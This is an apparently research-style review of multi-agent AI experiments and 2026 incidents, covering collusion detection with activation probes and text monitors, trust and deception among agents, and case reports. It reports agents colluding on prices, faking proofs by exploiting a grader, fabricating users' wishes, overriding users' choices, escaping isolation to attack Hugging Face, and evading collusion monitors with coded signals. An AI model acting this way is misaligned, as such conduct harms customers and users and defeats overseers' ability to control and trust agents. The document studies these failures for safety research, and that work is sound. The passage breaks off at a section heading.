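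Anthropic suspects that a peaceful outcome depends on whether an agent considers what the others think and how they will react, and whether it is willing to stop and defer to a person when its instructions lead to a conflict. The company attributes the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring inability to consider others' goals. These agents seem to have reasoned too little about other minds, whereas the wary receiver in the ultimatum game did badly by reasoning too deeply. But recognising a colleague isn't always enough. A Mythos Preview agent noted that locking the others out could harm "real colleagues" and still weighed that harm against an endless fight.

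The researchers observed recognition but didn't control it, so the runs don't establish that it caused the truces. They could test this by telling some agents at the start that two colleagues had different instructions. If those agents fought anyway, the main problem would be how agents act on what they know.

Some truces also left room for hidden motives. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three versions of the program. In one, the Rust agent expected Rust to win and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour its own side. The other two lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. They may have thought the contest fair or missed what the Rust agent stood to gain from it. The observer in the budget case could likewise miss the motive behind a reasonable-sounding request for testing money.

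A LessWrong post about the study raises the question of whether Anthropic deliberately trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If it did, the high truce rate might partly reflect a general willingness to compromise rather than a better understanding of what others want, and a target with a hidden goal could exploit that willingness.

### Trusting a source that lies

The same study found Claude models too trusting. In one experiment, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts had reported. Anthropic never told the listener that a source might be unreliable.

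As the dishonest scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The researchers compared the listeners with two simple rules, one that averages every report and one that drops a scout once two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second rule, which involves no theory of mind because a listener can follow it by recording which scouts were wrong, without considering their motives.

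Repeating a false claim can keep agents believing it. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) describes a scheduling task in which adversarial agents falsely claimed that a participant was travelling all week. The researchers took 220 cases in which an agent had accepted the claim and asked the same agent the question again. The answers were still false 58% of the time when the agent could see the whole conversation, but only 2% of the time when the researchers removed selected messages that repeated the claim.

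A source can also mislead without saying anything false. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), true evidence led agents to accept a rumour that it didn't support. The researchers then combined five such agents' reports by majority vote or gave them to a judge, another language model that could read the original evidence. Acceptance of the rumour was still between 60% and 75%. The facts were all true, so to detect the manipulation a reviewer would have had to ask whether they supported the conclusion, and perhaps why the source had chosen them.

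### Outvoting the agent that knows

Agents can also give too little weight to a source that is right. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that should have led the group to choose the better one.

Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option by majority vote in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, even though a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Four agents voting by coin toss would give the better option at least three votes in about 31% of runs, so most of the other models' discussions helped little or did harm.

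These scores combine two mistakes. An agent may never mention a fact that only it knows, or the others may hear the fact and still keep to the apparent consensus. Only the second mistake is misplaced distrust. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports a related problem, that teams of language models tend to put consensus above their most expert member. This wastes expertise, but it also makes it harder for one dishonest member to manipulate the team.

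### Why the same models trust too much and too little

Sonnet models attacked colleagues who meant no harm but kept relying on a scout that lied, so a general tendency to trust or distrust can't explain these results.

The situations differed in what the agent could see. In the codebase, the damage was obvious and blocked the agent's task. A scout's false report looked like any other helpful report, and an agent could detect the harm only by comparing several reports. In the group decisions, a fact that contradicted the group's view disrupted an agreement that would have completed the task. One explanation that fits all three is that the models react to whether a peer helps or hinders their task and seldom infer the peer's goal.

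Anthropic's related explanation is that models have had little experience of sources that try to exploit them, because most tests of models involve following instructions, where the only aim is to satisfy the user. Neither explanation has been tested directly, and the three tasks differ in many other ways. One test would repeat the scout experiment with a liar that always brings welcome news, then with one that always brings bad news. If the models catch the second liar much sooner, they are probably reacting to the obstacle.

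Mythos 5 did best on all three measures, so a model can improve at one task without getting worse at another. But some of its advantage may come from keeping better track of a long conversation. To show whether it also read motives better, an experiment would have to ask the agents what they thought their peers wanted.

### Rivals that understand each other

Agents can also read one another correctly and produce a bad outcome for somebody else. Anthropic had three to eight agents play a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers compete by setting prices. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. A seller gains customers by charging slightly less than the rest, so competition should push prices down towards cost.

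When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war would hurt everyone's margins. It had correctly judged what its rivals wanted and used this to propose a deal at the customers' expense. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

Without any direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weaker evidence of it than an explicit agreement. Sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if they were competing hard, but that price would be closer to cost.

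Agents sometimes failed to cooperate even when they could talk to one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

#### Copies make the same mistakes

Anthropic attributes this partly to how alike its agents are. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name. In another experiment, agents that could not coordinate managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. The agents seem to have treated the congestion as a fixed obstacle, though other agents were causing it by doing the same thing.

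The three agents in the codebase were also copies, so if one was inclined to suspect sabotage, the other two probably were too. Asking several copies for an opinion about a peer may therefore add little. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) had three copies of a model judge the same teammate. For the Claude models, all three were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Much of this overlap came from teammates that were hard for any observer to read, but with the more accurate models, part of it was specific to the model. In one set of cases, when one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a teammate, three others made the same mistake 78% of the time.

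### Agents that serve different people

Agents can coordinate badly without misreading anyone's motives. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and the shared goal of finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, many in code that a comparison group of agents working separately had not been told to search. In the code that both groups searched, they were about equally efficient. The agents with the forum hardly needed one another's work.

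Agents in swarms that had to build a fantasy game together depended on one another, and the games were poor. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked extensively on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

Coordination becomes harder still when agents represent different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each agent served one user. The study used 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each. The users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for compromise. The table gives results for teams whose members could send messages, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

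| What the users shared | What counted as success | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of the jobs completed | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of the changes added | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |
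| A group meal or trip | One user's particular request honoured | 44% | 88% | 37% | 75% |

Some of the coordinator's advantage comes from knowing every user's request without having to infer any, but the teams also had simpler problems. In the computing budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group meal and trip tasks, the agent that placed the order was nearly always sent a message about the request, but in a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message reached its context.

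Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of orders and Sonnet 5 in 62%, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without the rule. Therefore, many agents that disregarded a person's wishes had probably not read them.

#### Acting on a guess about someone else

In one of the meal scenarios, a man with coeliac disease wants only two gluten-free side dishes and doesn't want his colleagues to spend the shared budget on specially certified food for him. Another agent that sees only two side dishes beside his name could easily mistake them for an unfinished order and add a main course.

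Edits that went against a user's request occurred in 72% of Opus 5 episodes and 74% of Sonnet 5 episodes. When agents made such edits to another user's items, about 97% of the edits came before that user's agent had sent them any message. The count doesn't separate edits by motive, so it includes both well-meant corrections and attempts to save money for someone else.

In 58% of Opus 5 team episodes and 53% of Sonnet 5 team episodes, at least one agent also stated as fact something about a user's preferences, health, history or wishes that none of its information supported. Such a claim can mislead every other agent about what the user wants, and they have little reason to doubt it if it comes from the user's own representative.

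Claude Opus 5 identified these claims. A program then confirmed that the agent had written those exact words, and in a second request Opus 5 looked for supporting information it might have missed in the first. Paliskara and colleagues didn't check these judgements against human ones, and they don't claim that the fabrications caused the poor results. With house rules about consulting one another, the agents honoured more requests but fabricated claims at almost the same rate.

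In the computing budget experiment, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with such interference usually had better group results, so an agent whose job disappears can't assume that a rival wanted to hurt it. The other agent may have been making room for more important work.

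### What wariness costs

Developers can make agents warier, but this may also make them refuse harmless requests. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects with OpenAI models, most of them from 2024. The researchers simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction. If the instruction spread and an agent carried it out, that agent would destroy the laboratory's equipment.

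The researchers tried four defences. Two were general safety instructions, and two were "vaccines", false memories of having dealt safely with a malicious message. Each kind had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also works to stop the malicious instruction from spreading.

| Defence | Runs in which the laboratory escaped damage |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
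| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

On average, the active vaccine cut disasters from 23.3% of runs to 10%, but results varied widely between models. The weakest, GPT-4o mini, avoided damage in only half of its runs. A passive vaccine made no difference, while an active one raised the figure to 86.1%.

Peigné and colleagues then gave agents odd but harmless instructions in 5,400 trials with different models and defences. Agents with defences tended to follow these instructions less often. For some models, but not all, the safest agents were also the most suspicious and the least cooperative. A test that used only malicious instructions would have missed this trade-off.

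A colleague with different instructions will often do things that seem odd but are harmless. If the agents in the shared codebase had been quicker to treat unusual behavior as an attack, they would probably have fought sooner.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Even an accurate observer can raise mostly false alarms if hidden goals are rare. Suppose 1 agent in 100 has a hidden goal, and an observer catches 90% of these agents but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 agents, it flags 90 of the 100 with a hidden goal and 990 of the 9,900 without one. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags are right, or 1 in 12:

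$$P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 0.083.$$

The same observer's flags would be right much more often where deception is common. In the scout experiment, where one source in four lied, 75% of its flags would be right with the same error rates. In the shared codebase, no agent started with a hostile goal, so every flag for a hostile starting goal would be wrong. An observer therefore needs some idea of how common hidden goals are around it to decide how seriously to take its own suspicion.

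A better detector helps mainly if it raises fewer false alarms. If the observer caught every hidden goal but still flagged 10% of the other agents, only 9% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90% of hidden goals but flagged only 1% of the other agents, 48% of its flags would be right.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be useful. It raises the probability that an agent has a hidden goal from 1% to about 8%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 0.1%. In the budget case, the more cautious observer's threshold for refusing a request was 10%. If every agent with a hidden goal makes self-serving requests, a single flag leaves the probability just below that threshold, so the observer should approve the request if it has no other options. But it would make sense to ask for invoices first.

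A second check with the same error rates would raise the probability to 45% if it also flagged the target and its errors were independent of the first check's. Another copy of the same model may not make independent errors, since copies of Opus 5.5 repeated some of each other's misreadings. If the second copy repeated 78% of the first copy's false alarms, only about 10% of the agents flagged by both would have a hidden goal, even if the second copy confirmed every correct flag. An outside audit of the invoices would probably be more informative because it relies on different evidence.

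## Experiments: detecting goals shared secretly by several agents

Agents can also collude, meaning they secretly cooperate towards an end that their principals or the other agents did not approve. In the budget case, the outside auditor might be an agent that has a secret agreement with the target. The target pads some of its estimates and tells the auditor which ones, and the auditor examines only the others. The observer then sees a target that welcomes audits and an auditor that finds nothing wrong.

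### Why a shared goal is harder to see

Colluding agents can divide a plan so that each part looks innocent. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, built several such scenarios for a benchmark called NARCBench. In one scenario, two of four stock analysts secretly want an investment committee to favour a particular stock. One praises it and the other raises doubts about the alternatives. An honest analyst could have made either argument. In another, one agent writes code with a planted security flaw, and a second writes tests that look thorough but avoid the flawed part.

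Dividing the work also makes it hard to assign responsibility, which *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists as an open problem. The second agent's tests alone don't show whether they missed the flaw by accident. An observer needs evidence of a connection between the two agents to blame both.

The observer also has more possibilities to consider. Among $n$ agents, $2^n - n - 1$ groups of two or more could be colluding, which is 11 groups for four agents and more than a million for twenty. The more groups an observer checks, the more likely one is to look suspicious by chance.

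Partners can also give ordinary words a secret meaning. In NARCBench's blackjack scenario, one player counts cards and another places large bets. They agree on a code in private, and the counter then uses casual table talk to signal when the remaining cards favour the players. An observer can read everything said at the table and still miss the signal.

An observer built on the same model as the colluders may share their blind spots, as copies of Opus 5.5 did when they misread the same teammates. The evidence on collusion is less clear. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) asked two language models to find colluders in discussions among agents built on Qwen3-14B. At thresholds that falsely flagged 1% of honest discussions, another copy of Qwen3-14B caught 10% of collusion attempts and Mistral-Small-24B caught 25%, but averaged over all thresholds, the two did equally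 well. Mistral's advantage at the strict threshold may also be due to its larger size rather than to different blind spots.

### When agreement is evidence of collusion

Suppose two agents each choose "high" or "low" in every round, and each chooses high half the time. They agree in half the rounds if they choose independently and in every round if they collude. An observer that watches only one agent sees the same random mix of choices in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however long it watches. It has to compare the two agents' choices to tell whether they are colluding.

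If the agents choose independently, the probability of 20 agreements in a row is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one in a million. This is strong evidence against independence if the observer picked the pair in advance. It is weaker if the observer searched for a suspicious pair. Among 1,000 independent agents there are about 500,000 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair agrees 20 times in a row is more than one in three.

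Strong evidence against independence can be weak evidence of collusion. Two copies of one model that read the same market report may make the same choice without any contact. If such copies agree 95% of the time, they will agree 20 times in a row with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. Colluding agents that always agree would make this run of agreements only 2.8 times as likely. An observer that began with a 1% suspicion of collusion should raise it to a little under 3%.

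The observer needs to know how often the same agents would agree without colluding. It can find out by giving the same information to fresh copies that have never been in contact. If those copies agree about half the time, 20 agreements by the original pair are very suspicious. If the copies agree 95% of the time, those 20 agreements mean little. Cutting off communication between the original pair isn't enough, because they may have planned their choices beforehand.

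An observer that controls what the agents see can run a more direct test. Each round, it tosses a coin, shows the result to only one agent and makes the result relevant to that agent's choice. If the other agent's choices follow the coin, information must have passed between them, because the second agent could not work out how the coin landed just by reasoning like the first.

Agents can share information without colluding, so the observer also has to ask what they used it for. Rose and colleagues' full definition of collusion has three conditions: the agents communicate, they take an action that harms others, and they would not have taken it without the communication. In practice, the researchers drop the last condition because testing it means rerunning events without the messages. A rerun would help explain why the Claude sellers matched one another's prices.

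### Coordination without conversation

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of GPT-4o agents that could communicate with pairs that couldn't. The agents played four simple games, including the prisoner's dilemma, either once or for ten rounds. Some pairs exchanged messages in English and some exchanged nothing. Others had to communicate by sending ten numbers each round, with no instructions about what the numbers meant. For comparison, some agents produced ten numbers without being told to communicate, and others received numbers from a random number generator.

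The numbers that agents sent as messages were much less random than numbers they produced for no stated purpose or numbers from the generator. Buscemi and colleagues measured this with entropy, scaled so that it is 1 if every number is equally common and 0 if the agents always send the same one. For ordinary decimal numbers in single-round games, the messages scored between 0.39 and 0.54, compared with about 0.96 for numbers produced for no stated purpose and 0.98 for numbers from the generator. Agents often sent numbers from the payoff table. In Harmony, a game in which cooperating is always the better choice, 65% of the numbers were 5.

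This pattern was already present in single-round games, where the agents had no time to develop a shared code, so it doesn't show that they had one. Two copies of GPT-4o may both tend to repeat numbers from their instructions, just as two copies of another model may both tend to choose "high". One way to check would be to swap an agent's messages with those from another run of the same game and see whether its partner's choices change.

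The decimal messages changed how the agents played in some games but not in others. In single-round Snowdrift, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, no form of communication made a visible difference. It mattered much more whether the researchers had told the agents to be cooperative or selfish. But when a cooperative agent met a selfish one in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, decimal messages clearly reduced cooperation, as did messages in English. The same happened in Stag Hunt, where cooperating benefits a player only if the other cooperates too.

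For the ten-round games, Buscemi and colleagues measured how closely changes in cooperation under each condition matched those in pairs that spoke English. The correlation was 0.49 for pairs that sent decimal messages and 0.44 for pairs that sent nothing, so the games' incentives alone produced most of the similarity. The extra 0.05 is weak evidence that the decimal messages helped, since each combination of game, personalities and communication had only 20 runs.

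The agents sent numbers because the researchers told them to, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would invent such a channel on their own. It also covers only one model, from 2024. Buscemi and colleagues also tried Claude and Mistral models, but found those models' play too unstable for the comparison.

### Looking inside several agents

Messages can carry meanings that a reader cannot recover, which limits text monitoring. Rose and colleagues therefore tried to detect collusion from the agents' activations, using four open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B and GPT-OSS 20B.

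The researchers began with 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine, hiring and finance. In each, four agents discuss two options in public and then vote. They ran each scenario once with honest agents and once with two colluders, who had a private channel for planning and secret instructions to promote the worse option. In one scenario, a hospital committee must decide which of two patients receives a liver. The hospital's largest donor wants it to go to the patient with the worse prognosis, and the colluders must present this as a medical judgement. The researchers kept only the runs in which both colluders coordinated and voted for their assigned option, which left 36 of 50.

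They trained a linear probe on these runs to distinguish colluders from honest agents. The probe scores each agent, and a higher score means the agent's activations look more like a colluder's. The researchers then tried five ways of combining the four agents' data into one score for the group.

| Method | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest score of any agent |
| Deception Split | The average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest |
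| Asymmetry Probe | A classifier based on the scores' average, variance, range and Deception Split |
| Sorted Concatenation | A classifier that reads all the agents' activations, arranged from highest score to lowest |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between agents' activations, without the probe's scores |

If four agents score 1.5, 1.3, 0.1 and −0.1, Peak Suspicion is 1.5 and Deception Split is 1.4. If instead there is one unusual but honest agent and the scores are 1.5, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, Peak Suspicion is still 1.5, but Deception Split falls to 0.9. Deception Split is better at distinguishing a colluding pair from one odd agent, but it assumes the observer knows there are two colluders. Rose and colleagues argue from statistical theory that no method is known to be best for every group size and signal strength.

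#### How well the probes did

The researchers then tested the probes on new situations without retraining them. One set had 72 runs of six other kinds of task, including the stock recommendations and the software tests. Another had 40 blackjack runs, half of them with a colluding pair. Each pair invented its own code and played eight hands alongside two honest agents.

Rose and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run has a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. The table gives the best and worst of the five methods for each model.

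| Model | Committees, best | Six other tasks, best | Six other tasks, worst | Blackjack, best | Blackjack, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The results for GPT-OSS cover only three of the six other tasks, because in the rest it refused to collude or its attempts didn't meet the researchers' criteria.

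The best scores are somewhat optimistic because they depend on choosing the method after seeing the results, whereas an observer would have to choose one before knowing who was colluding. Activation Alignment did best for GPT-OSS on both blackjack and the other tasks, but on the other tasks it did worst for the three remaining models. Performance also varied between tasks. With Qwen, Peak Suspicion scored 1.00 on code review and 0.32 on the task with misleading software tests.

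A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion when false alarms must be rare. When the researchers allowed false alarms in only 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of the collusion in the six other tasks. That figure is rough because, with only 36 honest runs, a single false alarm exceeds the 1% limit. In blackjack, Activation Alignment caught every collusive run at the same limit.

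#### How reading the text compared

Language models that read the blackjack conversations did much worse. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when told to look for suspicious behaviour, marked every run as collusion, including the honest ones. When Rose and colleagues gave a Claude Sonnet model examples from the probes' training data, it caught 11 of the 20 collusive runs. The text monitors could tell collusive runs from honest ones only after seeing examples of the kind of code the players used.

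Text monitors may do badly because they misinterpret the text or because it contains little evidence. Mohsin and Rahman tried to separate these explanations using committee discussions based on NARCBench's scenarios. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the assigned option before the vote. They then built a classifier that was given the option every agent had supported in each round. At a false alarm rate of 1% on honest discussions, it caught only 5% of collusion attempts. Tone and word choice may contain other clues, but much of the problem seems to be the third cause of failure, evidence that doesn't distinguish the goals.

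### What the probes detect

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent followed them.

To try to prevent this, Rose and colleagues varied the wording of the instructions and gave all four agents the same final prompt. They also trained a control probe to tell two random groups of honest agents apart, and it couldn't. But none of those agents had instructions to collude, so the control doesn't show whether the main probe detects such instructions. The instructions also remained in the colluders' system prompts, where they could affect the activations.

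Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions as the colluders but refused to follow them. A probe trained by NARCBench's method couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe, trained to classify refusers as honest, distinguished them perfectly. But the refusers' prompts included a note that they had declined, and the probe could have detected that note rather than their decision. When they removed the instructions, the note and the private messages and recomputed the activations for the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61.

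Some of that fall may have come from giving the probe inputs unlike its training data. The researchers also trained a probe on agents that all received identical prompts and chose for themselves whether to collude. This probe scored 0.73 after the same removal, so the agents' decisions seem to leave some trace in their activations. But even the best version caught only 45% of attempts, with false alarms in 1% of honest discussions.

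NARCBench scores committee runs after the vote. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches an AUROC of 0.99 at that point, but detects nothing before the vote. NARCBench's perfect committee scores are therefore little evidence that a probe could warn in time to stop the colluders. The blackjack games have no vote, but their colluders also had secret instructions, so the probes may have detected those instructions instead of the signalling.

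A probe that detects secret instructions could still help an operator who can't see them, for example when an intruder has slipped them into an agent's input. To test a goal that appears in no prompt, Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on colluders' replies and others on honest ones. The probe that had learned to count refusers as honest distinguished the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its usual threshold, it also raised an alarm in 21% of runs with the agents trained on honest replies and 28% of runs with the original model. The agents trained on colluders' replies may also have picked up the colluders' style, which the probe could have detected instead of a goal.

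### Collusion that nobody planted

Rose and colleagues also ran a more informative test, using the probes on agents that had no instructions to collude. The task came from an earlier experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents decide whether to accept each other's work, but a software fault prevents them from sending enough of it to check properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did something the researchers counted as collusion. Sorted Concatenation, the best of the five methods, had an AUROC of 0.73, and three of the others did no better than guessing.

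The agents gave collusion as a reason in only 2 of the 229 rounds, according to Claude Sonnet 5. But Rose and colleagues don't know whether the agents deliberately did each other favours or judged badly. As with the agents that always chose alike, a comparison could help tell which. An agent is probably just lenient if it also accepts equally incomplete work from a stranger that will never review the agent's work.

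Text can also be the better source of evidence. When Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to conversations released from the original experiment, its AUROC was 0.50. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

### Larger groups and limited access

NARCBench's main results come from groups of four agents with two colluders. Rose and colleagues also tested groups of eight using Qwen3-32B. When two of the eight colluded, the best AUROC stayed at 1.00 in blackjack but fell from 0.88 to 0.64 on the six other tasks. Real systems may contain hundreds of agents, and the observer usually won't know how many are colluding.

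Mohsin and Rahman used a method that doesn't require knowing the number of colluders in advance. It ranks the agents by score, then compares the top agent with the rest, the top two with the rest, and so on. For eight agents, this takes seven comparisons instead of 254, one for each possible group of one to seven agents. Before the vote, the method identified the exact set of colluders, but it used a probe that mostly detected which agents had received the instructions.

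When Mohsin and Rahman told colluders about the monitor and asked them to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 55% at the same threshold. False alarms also fell almost to zero, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained to evade the monitor might do better, but the researchers didn't test any.

All these probes need access to every agent's activations. A company that runs all the agents itself on open models can have this access, and so can a developer monitoring its own models. The observer in the budget case can't see the activations of the target or the auditor, so it would have to look for collusion in their behavior. It could ask a second auditor that has never been in contact with the target to recheck a random sample of the estimates. If the second auditor finds padding much more often than the first, the first is either less competent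 or protecting the target. To find out which, the observer could give the first auditor padded estimates from other companies and see whether it misses those too.

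## Case reports: how agents judged their peers in open-ended settings

In most of the experiments on hidden goals, researchers planted the goal and so knew which agents had it. In several incidents in 2026, groups of AI agents cheated or attacked other computer systems although nobody had told them to. Their messages, and in some cases their private reasoning, give some idea of how they judged one another.

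### A cheat that spread through a shared library

Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems to see how they would collaborate. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the result in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026). According to tbreak, a technology news site, all the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and shared a core prompt that presented them as peers at a scientific conference, but each had its own mathematical persona. They could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof a grading program accepted. The prompt required genuine proofs and stated that cheating would earn no credit.

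In the first 57 minutes, the agents genuinely solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grading program that let it submit fake proofs. Other agents saw the fakes in the library and copied the method, and within 27 minutes the group had faked solutions to the other 34 problems. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the paper's breakdown of how the agents responded.

| Group | Agents out of 100 | What they did |
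|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5 | Hesitated or refused, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat and warned peers or complained to the organisers |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on genuine proofs until no problems were left |

Before anyone found the flaw, agents that cared about mathematics and agents that cared only about credit would both have submitted genuine proofs, so no one could have told them apart by their submissions. A fake proof was much better evidence of an agent's motives, because an agent that wants genuine proofs has almost no reason to submit a fake one. An overwritten file in Anthropic's shared codebase was weaker evidence, since a well-meaning colleague could easily have done that.

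The 62 unaware agents could have found this evidence in the library. The paper attributes their ignorance to the speed of the cheating, so the agents seem to have missed the evidence rather than misread it.

Of the 38 agents that noticed, 24 objected and 14 cheated, even though they all had the same weights and almost the same instructions. An agent that predicted its peers' behavior from its own would often have been wrong.

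The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes several of the whistleblowers. An agent called prover-beta checked the library, told three peers that they had been "swindled", filed complaints and stopped work. Another, prover-rho, confirmed on its own machine that the flaw was real but declined to use it. It posted a public warning, reported the problem to the organisers and quit.

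The converts also understood what their peers were doing, but they took it as a reason to cheat too. Prover-mu at first feared losing credit, then saw that nobody was punishing the cheats and wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". Honest agents were also running out of problems, because each problem closed to everyone else once one agent's proof was accepted. Prover-nu tried to compete "with math alone" and began cheating only after others had repeatedly beaten it with fake proofs. Similarly, if the observer in the budget case found that the target was padding its estimates and getting away with it, the observer might start padding its own.

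Prover-phi, one of the whistleblowers, also guessed that the organisers had planted the unsolved problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". The Next Web calls this guess correct, but it also reports that nobody had set out to test whether the agents would cheat. If nobody had, prover-phi misjudged the organisers even though it was right about its peers. Its guess also makes its own behaviour harder to interpret, because an agent that thinks its honesty is being tested has an extra reason to be honest.

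### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. By 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

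OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the logs at its offices for six days. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' private reasoning. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

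#### Why agents joined

Agents on the board could see one another's messages, files and chosen names, which often referred to their tasks. They couldn't see one another's reasoning. For many of them, the vulnerability they had to use didn't give them a way in. They wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway and said so on the board, so their peers could see this aim, though it was hidden from OpenAI.

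The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. METR used an AI model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining at the busiest time. According to the labels, 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 had been assigned by another agent, and 21 wanted to help peers. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

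Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This second agent knew what its peers were doing and that it was unauthorised, but it shared their aim and treated their participation as a reason to join, so none of the four causes of failure describes it well.

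Other agents may not have thought much about their peers' aims. One coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. METR suggests that agents may have taken such messages as instructions. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks its training contributed to this by teaching agents to work as subagents, which carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. An agent that treats a message as an order has no need to ask what the sender wants, and not asking is the first cause of failure.

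Some assignments asked an agent to risk its own task so that the others could learn something. In one case, an agent hesitated to give up its remaining budget, and a peer told it that it had nothing to lose because the scorer would reject its answer anyway. The agent's reasoning suggests that it eventually agreed. But the peer was wrong, because the scorer didn't make the check that the agents expected. The agents that gave up their tasks could have passed with answers they already had. The peer seems to have believed what it said, so looking for bad motives would not have exposed the mistake, and the agent needed to ask how the peer knew what the scorer would do.

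#### When agents doubted a peer

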